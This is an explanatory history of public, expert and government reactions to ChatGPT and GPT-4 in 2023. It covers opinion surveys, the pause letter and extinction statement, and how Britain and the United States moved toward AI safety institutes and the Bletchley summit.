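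Stony Brook University's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports on two surveys about artificial general intelligence that Jason Jones and Steven Skiena ran in March 2021 and April 2023, each with nearly 500 people. The second group was more convinced that people could build such a system and more opposed to giving it human rights. Both groups weakly favoured building it, with no significant change between the surveys. This fits the idea that a leap changes what people believe AI can do more than what they want done about it. But Jones and Skiena recruited the second group through a different company, Prolific, because Google had closed the survey service they used in 2021. That alone could have produced some of the differences, and samples of this size could easily miss a shift of a few points.

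### Less acceptance in Switzerland

Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, looked at whether people would let AI make particular decisions. They surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, and weighted both samples to match the population. The questionnaire described seven decisions:

- detecting fake news on a social network
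- setting an insurance premium
- granting a loan
- making a medical diagnosis
- choosing whom to invite to a job interview
- stopping a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

For each decision, people rated how acceptable it would be "if this decision was made by an AI system", from "not acceptable at all" to "definitely acceptable". They also chose how much control a human should have. The instructions were to think of systems already in use and their obvious extensions, not machines like Skynet from the *Terminator* films.

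| Answer, averaged over the seven decisions | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Not acceptable at all | 23.9% | 30.1% |
| Rather not acceptable | 23.4% | 22.0% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| Only a human should decide, without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| AI should decide alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |

Total opposition (the first two rows combined) rose about 5 points, from 47% to 52%. Much of the change was therefore existing opposition becoming stronger. Most people still wanted humans and AI to work together in some way, though that share fell from 72% to 67%.

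This result is odd because ChatGPT wasn't built to make any of the seven decisions. A chatbot's ability to write poems is little evidence of whether a bank's software can judge a loan. Some people may have carried over their unease about one kind of AI to the rest, or perhaps ChatGPT's confident mistakes put them off automated decisions generally. Baumann and colleagues can't tell which, because they asked about ChatGPT only in 2023. By then 96% of respondents had heard of it and 45% had tried it.

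University graduates' views stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Women's acceptance fell significantly for five of the seven decisions, while men's fell significantly only for loans. French speakers grew noticeably less accepting in medical cases. In the United States, searches for ChatGPT were most common in highly educated counties. If the same was true in Switzerland, the people who knew the chatbot best may have changed their minds least. That would match the British experiment in which using ChatGPT made people slightly less worried about AI.

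The two surveys were 17 months apart, so the fall in acceptance could have begun before ChatGPT or only after GPT-4. Baumann and colleagues therefore describe it as associated with the boom in generative AI, which also includes the image generators of 2022.

### No panic in the Netherlands

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) tested whether newspapers had spread the worry. They looked for a moral panic, a burst of hostile public debate that exaggerates a threat. The researchers surveyed the same group of Dutch adults repeatedly during 2023. The first round that asked about ChatGPT produced 1,212 usable responses, and the last produced 750. People who had heard of ChatGPT rated how much it would affect society and whether it would make society worse or better.

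| 2023 | Jan/Feb | Mar/Apr | Jul/Aug | Sep/Oct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had heard of ChatGPT | 56% | 73% | 84% | 88% |
| Effect on society (1 = none, 7 = large) | 4.83 | 5.17 | 5.09 | 5.11 |
| Direction (1 = worse, 7 = better) | 3.58 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 3.59 |

The averages in the last row are a little below the midpoint of 4, so people leaned slightly towards pessimism, but they were no more pessimistic in autumn than in winter. Dubèl and colleagues report a small trend towards more positive views, which by these averages is mostly a recovery from a dip in March and April. GPT-4 and the pause letter came out in those weeks, but the dip was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, and was gone by the summer. The dip may also partly reflect a change in who was responding, because people answered the question only once they had heard of ChatGPT.

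To test the effect of the news, Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles on ChatGPT from eleven Dutch news titles. They used software to label each sentence about ChatGPT as negative, neutral or positive. They estimated what each person had seen in the four weeks before a survey from how often that person read each outlet, how much it had published and in what tone.

News coverage seems to have made more people aware of ChatGPT without making them more worried about it. People who saw more coverage learned about ChatGPT sooner. Among those who hadn't yet heard of it, the statistical model predicts that 54% of people with high exposure would hear of it by the next survey, compared with 45% of people with low exposure. But neither the tone nor the strength of the coverage had a detectable effect on how large or how harmful people expected ChatGPT's impact to be. The coverage also became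 less negative over the year.

This doesn't entirely rule out media influence. People reported their reading habits only once, at the start. The method also compares readers of different outlets, so it would miss the effect of a warning that every outlet carried at the same time, as arguably happened with the extinction statement. The panel was not a random sample, and it had no measurements from before ChatGPT, so it could not detect any jump in worry before January.

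Ipsos found that the share of Dutch people who were nervous about AI products rose by 14 points between late 2021 and mid-2023, while the share who saw more benefits than drawbacks rose from 33% to 43%. Both could have risen because many people became more nervous and more hopeful at once. Such people would give much the same answer as before if asked only whether ChatGPT would improve society.

### ChatGPT, or the spring of 2023?

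Pollsters asked too rarely to date the rise precisely. The table shows how wide the gaps were:

| Survey | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 1–7 Nov 2021 | 12–18 Dec 2022 | +1 point |
| Pew Research Center: same question | 12–18 Dec 2022 | 31 Jul–6 Aug 2023 | +14 points |
| Monmouth University: worried about human existence | 30 Mar–2 Apr 2015 | 26–30 Jan 2023 | +11 points |
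| YouGov: AI among top three extinction threats | Feb 2022 | 31 May–1 Jun 2023 | +10 points |
| Ipsos: AI products make me nervous | 19 Nov–3 Dec 2021 | 26 May–9 Jun 2023 | +12 points |
| IT Brief New Zealand on the Sentience Institute: perceived threat | Nov–Dec 2021 | Apr–Jun 2023 | Up |
| Stony Brook University: whether to build general AI | Mar 2021 | Apr 2023 | No significant change |
| Baumann and colleagues: AI decisions not acceptable at all | 20 Jan–12 Feb 2022 | 26 Jul–22 Aug 2023 | +6 points |

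The percentage-point changes are similar in size, but they measure different things. In YouGov's polling, a very small group more than doubled, growing by 10 points, while in Pew's, a minority grew by 14 points and became a majority.

Only Pew asked the same question before ChatGPT, between ChatGPT and GPT-4, and after GPT-4. Its figures show that concern rose sometime between 18 December and 31 July. ChatGPT could have contributed more slowly, as people used it at work or heard about cheating in schools, and so could Bing Chat, GPT-4 and the warnings that followed. The figures are good evidence against immediate alarm over ChatGPT, but they can't separate the effect of GPT-4 from that of the pause letter, which appeared eight days later.

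The rise in extinction worries that YouGov found has the strongest link to the spring of 2023, and was probably due more to the warnings than to any release. The rise Monmouth found can't be due to GPT-4, which came out six weeks later. ChatGPT may have caused some of it, but how much is unknown. Neither model caused the growth in British support for contingency planning between 2016 and 2022. The Ipsos, Swiss and Sentience Institute results could reflect almost any event of 2022 or early 2023.

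The rise seems to have stopped by the end of May, at least in Britain. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* found answers to all its questions essentially unchanged between May and the week of the government's AI summit in November, despite more headlines about doom. Later surveys suggest the new level lasted. Pew Research Center's share was again 52% in June 2026, and Ipsos, in a text carried by the Social Science Research Council, says attitudes have moved little since the jump it attributes to ChatGPT.

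### What were people worried about?

People worried mostly about jobs and everyday life. Even before ChatGPT, concerned respondents to Pew's 2021 survey mentioned lost jobs, surveillance and hacking, and a lack of human connection, according to NPR's *Here's how Americans view facial recognition and driverless cars* (2022). In a May 2023 YouGov survey, 52% of Britons said AI first made them think of its effects on things like work and society, while 17% said an apocalypse. In the Ipsos survey, 36% of workers expected AI to replace their current job, and more people expected it to worsen the job market than to improve it. Americans seem to have worried more about other people's jobs than their own, since few expected a significant impact on their own jobs, according to TechNewsWorld.

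Many people were also concerned about misuse and privacy. In Monmouth's January poll, 65% thought it very likely that students would cheat with programs like ChatGPT, and 78% said it would be bad for AI to write news articles. In Pew's August survey, 53% said AI did more to hurt than help people keep their information private, but more people thought it helped than hurt with shopping online and looking after their health.

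*Public attitudes to data and AI*, a British government tracker from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, surveyed over 4,200 people online in both the summer of 2022 and August 2023. It found that a growing share expected AI to have a net negative effect on society, and that people often used words like "scary" and "worry". The most widespread concerns were that AI would take jobs and weaken human creativity and problem-solving. Many people also recognised existential risks, which the centre attributed to how visible the subject had been in the preceding months.

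Fewer people worried about extinction than about jobs, but worry about extinction had changed more. Monmouth's figures for jobs were flat at a very high level, while worry about human existence had room to grow. YouGov's similar question to Americans, on AI ending the human race, dates only from April 2023, so there is no earlier figure. In Britain the change may have been shallow. People were far more likely than in 2022 to name AI as a possible cause of human extinction, but the share who expected extinction in their lifetime stayed at about one in ten.

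## Did GPT-4 bring about the open letters of 2023?

The Future of Life Institute dated its pause letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter's main demand was that all AI labs stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The model's release probably determined when the letter appeared and how urgent it sounded. But most of the letter's reasoning predated ChatGPT, and the two most prominent scientists who changed their minds that spring had begun to do so before GPT-4 came out.

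### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a public, verifiable pause that included every important developer. It asked governments to impose the pause if the companies couldn't arrange one quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit. The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, certification of AI systems, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Scherer and Brundage had proposed several of these measures years before.

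Judging by the letter's notes, GPT-4 supplied the evidence that advanced AI was close, while the case that it was dangerous had been in print for years. The institute cited twelve works for the claim that AI poses profound risks, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and eleven of them came out before ChatGPT. It cited two for the claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", both about GPT-4: OpenAI's technical report and a study by Microsoft researchers that appeared on 22 March, the date of the letter.

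Other releases mattered too. The letter complained of an "out-of-control race" in recent months, when Microsoft had opened Bing Chat and Google had announced Bard. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks who signed it, told WNYC Studios that the motive was the unexpected rise of systems "like ChatGPT and then GPT-4". GPT-4 was also a convenient threshold because it was widely known, but it was imprecise. OpenAI hadn't disclosed the model's size or the computing power used to train it, so outsiders would have struggled to tell when a rival had surpassed it.

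Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories by 29 March, when the letter made the news. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI helped create the image generator Stable Diffusion. The total later passed 31,000. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic didn't sign.

Yudkowsky didn't sign the letter either, because he thought it asked for too little. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023), published in *Time* that day, called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. He wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if enforcing the halt required it. GPT-4 can't have caused his concern, because he had been warning about AI for many years, but it may have helped him reach the readers of a mass-market magazine.

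### Hinton, Bengio and Hofstadter

Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Bengio and Yann LeCun. He didn't sign the pause letter, but Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers* reported that he told Google in March he was leaving. The *New York Times* broke the news on 1 May. Hamilton (2023) reported in *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* that his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people had "suddenly switched".

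GPT-4's launch on 14 March 2023 came too late to have started Hinton's worry about AI, though he could have come across an early version of the model in Bing Chat. According to The New Yorker's *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built* (2023), Hinton had earlier thought his research might pay off in a century. He had also always assumed that the brain worked better than the machines he was building. Time (2023) dates his change of mind to February 2023, when he had a "slow eureka moment" and realised that digital intelligence might already be better and just needed to get bigger. At the start of May, when GPT-4 had been public for less than seven weeks, he told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he hadn't slept properly for months.

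The systems Hinton named varied between interviews. Fortune (2023) reports that he told the BBC GPT-4 knew far more than any person but reasoned less well. AI Business' *Going Beyond Sci-Fi* also singles out GPT-4. The University of Toronto, where he taught, attributes his concern to ChatGPT, Google's language model PaLM and the ease with which digital systems can be copied and share what they learn. In Information Age's *Geoffrey Hinton realised mankind was history when AI got the joke*, the turning point is PaLM explaining why a joke was funny. Google had announced PaLM in April 2022, when the public couldn't use it. His point about copying didn't depend on any release, since software could be copied just as easily in 2015. Several systems, some of them known mainly to specialists, seem to have made him take that point seriously.

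Bengio has described his change of mind in the most detail. Before 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that people could lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio says he understood the argument but still believed that AI research was on a good course. He thought human-level AI was "decades to centuries away" and that society would benefit greatly before then.

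When ChatGPT came out, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its mistakes and found some, but within a month or two he was more impressed by its command of language. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in deliberate, step-by-step reasoning. He had argued in his own papers that this would need something new, and he had spent more than two years on a method that might close the remaining gap. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence, and signed the pause letter. Stuart Russell had already given him reasons to worry, but he put them aside while the danger seemed remote, which it no longer did after ChatGPT and GPT-4.

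Bengio's shift was gradual. According to Time's *Yoshua Bengio*, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, then spent the winter and much of the spring adjusting. In early May, AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* still grouped him with LeCun as not quite agreeing with Hinton.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), which drew many people into AI. In Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, a podcast interview from 2023, he said he had once expected machines to take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind. He said several advances had changed his view, including Deep Blue's chess victory, Go programs, machine translation and ChatGPT. He now thought AI might eclipse people in five years, or twenty, and said the idea terrified and depressed him.

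The forum post *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* complicates this story. Hofstadter had publicly criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, but had voiced similar fears in private since at least 2014, before AlphaGo. The change in 2023 may partly have been in what he was willing to say in public. He also called it a deep mistake to treat the new systems as reliable authorities on the world, in a later text quoted by The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* (2023).

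These accounts deserve considerable weight. All three men said what they had believed before and named systems that changed their minds, and Hinton and Bengio were casting doubt on their own life's work, which people seldom do lightly. But they gave these accounts after the fact, and people tend to remember a gradual change of mind as a sudden one. Researchers who tried GPT-4 and carried on as before had no change of mind to describe to journalists. LeCun had the same evidence as his fellow prizewinners and wasn't alarmed. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who appeared alongside Hinton in Toronto, said she first became anxious about AI in 2018, after the scandal over the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica's misuse of Facebook data. She called Hinton's warnings about extinction "an interesting thought experiment".

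### The statement on extinction risk

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun, who led AI research at Meta, did not sign, and according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*, neither did Meta's executives.

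The sentence mentioned no model and called for no particular measure, which presumably made it easier for company heads to sign than a demand that they stop work. Its preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that it "can be difficult to voice concerns" about the worst risks and that the statement was meant to help. This is the problem in Yudkowsky's smoke-filled room, where everyone waits for somebody else to look worried, but here the center got hundreds of people to speak at once.

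The May 2023 statement on extinction risk came eleven weeks after GPT-4, so its link to the model is looser than the pause letter's. Some signatories had probably been worried for years, and Altman had written about the danger in 2015. For them, the pause letter and Hinton's resignation may have mattered more than GPT-4, because both made it more respectable to express such worries.

### What other researchers thought

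Surveys can show whether Hinton and Bengio were typical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) compares the AI Impacts survey from summer 2022, before ChatGPT, with a survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, after GPT-4 and both open letters.

| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2060 | 2047 |
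| Same question about every occupation | 2164 | 2116 |
| Chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment (median) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance that this happens because people can't control AI (median) | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome (mean) | 14% | 9% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 69% | 70% |

Researchers' forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years closer in about 14 months. It had moved by only one year in the previous six, even though AlphaGo beat Ke Jie and GPT-3 was released in that period. This is strong evidence that something in late 2022 or 2023 changed researchers' expectations, and the new models are the most plausible cause. The dates themselves deserve less trust, since researchers gave answers 69 years apart to two questions about nearly the same thing. Forecasts for 32 narrower milestones moved only one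 year closer on average, and 11 of them moved later.

Estimates of extinction risk did not change. Only 149 people answered the first extinction question in 2022, so the survey could have missed a small rise, but based on the published figures, the mean probably did not rise by more than about four percentage points. The share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%.

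So Bengio was typical in coming to expect human-level AI sooner, but researchers on average didn't come to think it more likely to end in disaster. These findings are compatible because the extinction questions asked in both years had no deadline, so a researcher could think the danger was closer without thinking it was greater. Bengio was alarmed largely because he thought it was close.

The field as a whole did not support slowing down either. Among researchers, 35% said that slower progress than at present over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 38% said faster progress would. About 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

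Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part, and critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to answer. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median estimate of 5%. A bigger limitation is that the two surveys drew separate samples, the second from six publication venues instead of two, so they show how the average moved but not how many individuals changed their minds.

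AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results by the end of October 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, now questions a standing panel of experts, which is a better way to detect changes of mind. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) revisits a question from the panel's first round, but that round took place in summer 2025, too late to measure the effect of GPT-4.

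### Hype, rivalry and present harms

Some of the sharpest criticism of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter came from people it had cited. The first work in the letter's notes is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper on the harms of large language models. Within days its listed authors, including Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" fed the hype around AI. They thought it distracted from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking data and concentrating power.

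The charge of distraction is only partly fair to the letter, whose questions about propaganda and lost jobs come before its question about machines replacing people. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, answered similar criticism of the May statement by saying that societies can manage several risks at once. Bengio had worked for years on discrimination and other social effects of AI, and his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* lists them among the harms already happening. He adds that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". These replies show that the signatories also cared about present harms, but they don't settle whether the press and politicians had time for both.

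Critics also suspected commercial motives. A freeze at the level of GPT-4 would have given OpenAI's rivals time to catch up, and two prominent signatories stood to gain, since Mostaque ran a competing company and Musk had registered a new AI company that same month. IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) remarked that the list of signatories in May read like a who's who of the people building the technology. Signing the one-sentence statement committed them to nothing, and a warning that a product might end the world also advertises how powerful it is. But commercial motives can't explain why the professors signed, or why Hinton gave up his job. When using the letters as evidence, it is probably safest to discount the executives and take the academics more seriously.

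### Public support, and no pause

In a YouGov poll in early April 2023, 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development and 13% opposed it. The wording probably raised support, because YouGov first told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter citing "profound risks to society and humanity", and gave no argument against a pause. In another YouGov poll that month, support was 58% to 61%, depending on the wording.

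Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with ties to effective altruism, repeated the poll in mid-April with wording it considered more neutral. It estimated that 51% of American adults supported a pause and 25% opposed one. That two-to-one margin is still large, but people can agree with a proposal they have just read about without much conviction. Nobody had asked the question before GPT-4, so the polls can't show whether the model increased support for a pause.

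The pause that the letter called for never happened. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he made no promise to stop and complained that the letter lacked technical detail. Musk, who had signed it, launched his company xAI in July. No government imposed the moratorium that the letter proposed as a fallback. Tan's model of a race would predict this, because each company expected to lose ground if it stopped while the others carried on.

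### A letter without a new model

The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental work, until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and the public strongly supports building it. This demand went further than the one in 2023, replacing a six-month limit with conditions to meet. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed, as did people from well outside the field, including Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

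The October 2025 letter came eleven weeks after GPT-5, about the same interval as between GPT-4 and the extinction statement, but it didn't mention GPT-5 or any other model. It concerned a kind of system that nobody had built, so readers had to accept an argument about the future. The institute's website lists 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as for the pause letter. These totals are a poor guide to how strongly people felt, because anyone could sign either text and hundreds of millions of people were using chatbots by 2025. But if a letter needed a new leap in capability to attract support, this one should have done worse.

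## Why did the US and UK governments turn to frontier AI in 2023?

AI developers never paused, but by the end of 2023 Britain and the United States had each announced an institute to test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. The US government had also told developers to report their safety tests. Neither government had promised any of this in January. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters all came before these decisions, so any of them could have been the cause. The order of events that spring and officials' own explanations help narrow down which it was.

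### Britain's first response was to spend money

British politicians had talked about dangerous AI for years without doing much about it. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of the UK's AI policy (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), reports that a House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and decided that AI's real risks were "far more mundane". In 2019 Boris Johnson, then prime minister, asked the UN General Assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators", but no policy followed immediately. In July 2022 his government proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, which would focus on high risks rather than hypothetical ones.

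ChatGPT didn't change the UK government's policy on AI regulation at first. *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper (a formal statement of policy), came out on 29 March, 15 days after GPT-4 and on the day the pause letter made the news. It set out five principles, including safety and fairness, for existing regulators to apply. Ministers planned no new AI regulator and, at first, no new law. They wrote that large language models had developed "beyond expectations" over four years, and gave existential risk from artificial general intelligence as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk for a central team to monitor. Officials had therefore noticed both the rapid progress and the argument about existential risk, but they kept the policy they had set in 2022. White papers take months to write, so this one is weak evidence of how the government reacted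 to GPT-4, but the government had had four months to react to ChatGPT.

On 13 March, the day before GPT-4's release, UK ministers announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots, as part of a review of foreign and defence policy. On 24 April they gave it £100 million. The government's press release, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, names ChatGPT and Google's Bard as examples of the technology. It justifies the spending mostly by economic growth, better public services and the need for "sovereign" British capability. It mentions safety repeatedly, but largely as a way to get businesses and the public to trust AI enough to use it. Officials planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. South Korea had responded to AlphaGo in much the same way, by funding AI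 so as not to fall behind.

### What changed in May

Six weeks after announcing the £100 million, ministers were describing AI in very different terms.

| Date in 2023 | Document | Main reasons for acting | Gravest danger mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | White paper | Growth, public trust, clearer rules for business | Existential risk, as an unlikely event |
| 24 April | Taskforce funding | Growth, public services, sovereign capability | Unsafe or unreliable systems, in general terms |
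| 24 May | Joint statement with company heads | Keeping pace with fast-moving AI | Existential threats |
| 7 June | Announcement of a global summit | The speed of AI, experts' warnings, British leadership | Danger to humanity, compared with pandemics and nuclear weapons |

The new language appears in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They had discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats". TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), citing two people with knowledge of the meeting, reports that Sunak surprised his visitors by asking, after polite talk about the economy, why they had signed a worrying declaration that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also got them to agree to let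 the taskforce test their new models before release.

The dates don't quite fit this story. The Center for AI Safety published that declaration on 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen the text while the center was still collecting signatures, or the two people may have merged separate memories. Either way, the declaration's publication can't have started his change of emphasis. The pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google both came early enough to have started it, and private briefings could have done so too. Hassabis briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). TIME reported that Matt Clifford, a technology investor on first-name terms with the heads of the top AI companies, helped design the taskforce that spring.

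The declaration did influence how ministers justified their next step. The UK government's *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, published on 7 June, cited leading experts who had warned "last week" that AI could endanger humanity. Five days later Sunak told a London technology conference that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us". *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* (Sanchez-Graells, 2023) observed at the time that claims of an existential threat seemed to have "jolted" Sunak into action.

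ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023) says policymakers were "in a state of panic" in June. The UK government probably was not panicking, because the press release announcing the summit also welcomed the data company Palantir's new European headquarters. Ministers also mentioned new London offices for OpenAI and Anthropic, the 50,000 people working in British AI, and the freedom to act quickly outside the European Union. Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of AI regulation, according to Alliance News' *Rishi Sunak to pitch UK as 'geographical home' of AI regulation* (2023). In October he said that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment, Computer Weekly reported.

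Commercial ambition explains Britain's wish to host a summit better than it explains the summit's focus on safety. The government had wanted to make the country an AI superpower since 2021, and until May 2023 it pursued this mainly through funding and a promise of light regulation. It then changed the purpose of the taskforce's £100 million budget. In June Sunak appointed Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had called for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI" in a *Financial Times* essay in April. Sunak's stated reasons, in the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, were economic growth and a duty to children and grandchildren to develop AI safely. Ministers told the UK Parliament that they had renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September. By late October Sunak was describing its budget as the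 largest any country had given to AI safety.

If the British government had wanted only growth, its April plan to buy AI for public services would have been a better use of the money. Its decision to spend the money differently is the best evidence that the warnings changed what it did as well as what it said.

### The calm before the storm

Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, gave MPs the fullest first-hand explanation a week after it ended. His evidence is in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). He said GPT-4 had been finished in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times as much invested in them. More investment reliably produces more capable systems, but nobody, including the makers, can predict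 exactly what a new system will be able to do. Sunak had concluded that this was "the calm before the storm".

Clifford considered the risk from existing models relatively low. In his account, ChatGPT and GPT-4 mattered more as signs of what their successors might do than for what they could already do. Slovic explains the reaction to Three Mile Island in a similar way. Clifford's reasoning is also an argument, since the listener has to extend a trend to systems nobody has built, but it must have been much easier to make to a prime minister once ChatGPT existed. Clifford was defending an event he had helped to organise and had had months to refine his reasons, so his account may make the decision seem more orderly than it was.

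The idea of a summit was older than any of this. Ritchie and colleagues note that the Lords committee had proposed a global meeting in London on the ethics of AI by the end of 2019. The one that eventually took place, at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023, had four main results, by Clifford's account:

- 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI.
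- They commissioned a report on the state of the science, with Bengio as chair.
- Nine companies agreed to work with a smaller group of friendly governments to test their next models before release.
- Two more summits would follow.

The agreement on testing was voluntary and contained few details, according to *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* (Perrigo, 2023). After the deal in May, officials had asked the companies for the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained system and a developer's most valuable property, but the companies refused. According to TIME, officials privately admitted that asking had been a mistake and decided that staying friendly with the companies was more important. They settled for testing through the companies' own computers, on condition that the companies kept no logs of the tests.

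On 2 November the UK government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, as announced in *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. The institute closely resembles the government monitoring that Whittlestone and Clark had proposed in 2021, and Clark's company, Anthropic, was one of the three companies at the May meeting. One would expect such a specific match if officials in 2023 chose from proposals that years of argument had already produced.

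The governments did not take up the stricter proposals. In his speech of 26 October, reproduced as *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's Speech on AI*, Sunak promised "not to rush to regulate" and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. At the end of 2023, the legal position for companies building frontier models was still the one set out in the March white paper.

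### What Biden saw

American policy also started with harms AI was already causing. In October 2022 the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles for problems such as algorithms that unfairly deny people credit. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which Congress had ordered two years earlier. ChatGPT could not have prompted either document, because it was released after the Blueprint was published and the framework was ordered.

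AI was on the White House's agenda before ChatGPT, but it was a low priority. *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile of President Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, describes a card on which he listed the technology problems he wanted to work on in early 2021. AI came last, after items such as antitrust and net neutrality.

In March 2023 Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, brought a laptop into the Oval Office to show him ChatGPT, according to Levy (2024), in *The Behind the Scenes Techno-Wizardry of Arati Prabhakar*. In the profile *Arati Prabhakar*, she recalls that they asked it about a fairly obscure legal case that Biden knew, then had it explain the case as if to a six-year-old, write a legal brief and write a song. Biden "immediately" asked how people would use it. Levy says the executive order that followed in October "all happened because ChatGPT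 had stunned the world".

Reed also remembers an argument made to him at a meeting that spring by Tristan Harris, a former Google employee, and two colleagues from the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit Reed had helped set up. They told him that society had lost its first battle with AI, over social media, and that the new tools would soon be able to find holes in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. Reed says the meeting strengthened his belief that generative AI would disrupt American life. When he explained the order to reporters in October, he repeated the three-second figure. He evidently remembered the briefing, partly because he could hear a cloned voice for himself.

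The rest of the sequence moved quickly for Washington:

| Date in 2023 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 May | The White House calls in the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Microsoft and Anthropic and gives them a month to suggest rules |
| 16 May | Altman tells a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models |
| 21 July | Seven companies make voluntary commitments, including outside testing before release |
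| 30 October | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 |

Senators also heard a demonstration on 16 May, when Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing he was chairing with a recording of software imitating his voice, reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. At a cabinet meeting that summer, members tried the chatbot, and one asked it to make a bioweapon, which it couldn't do.

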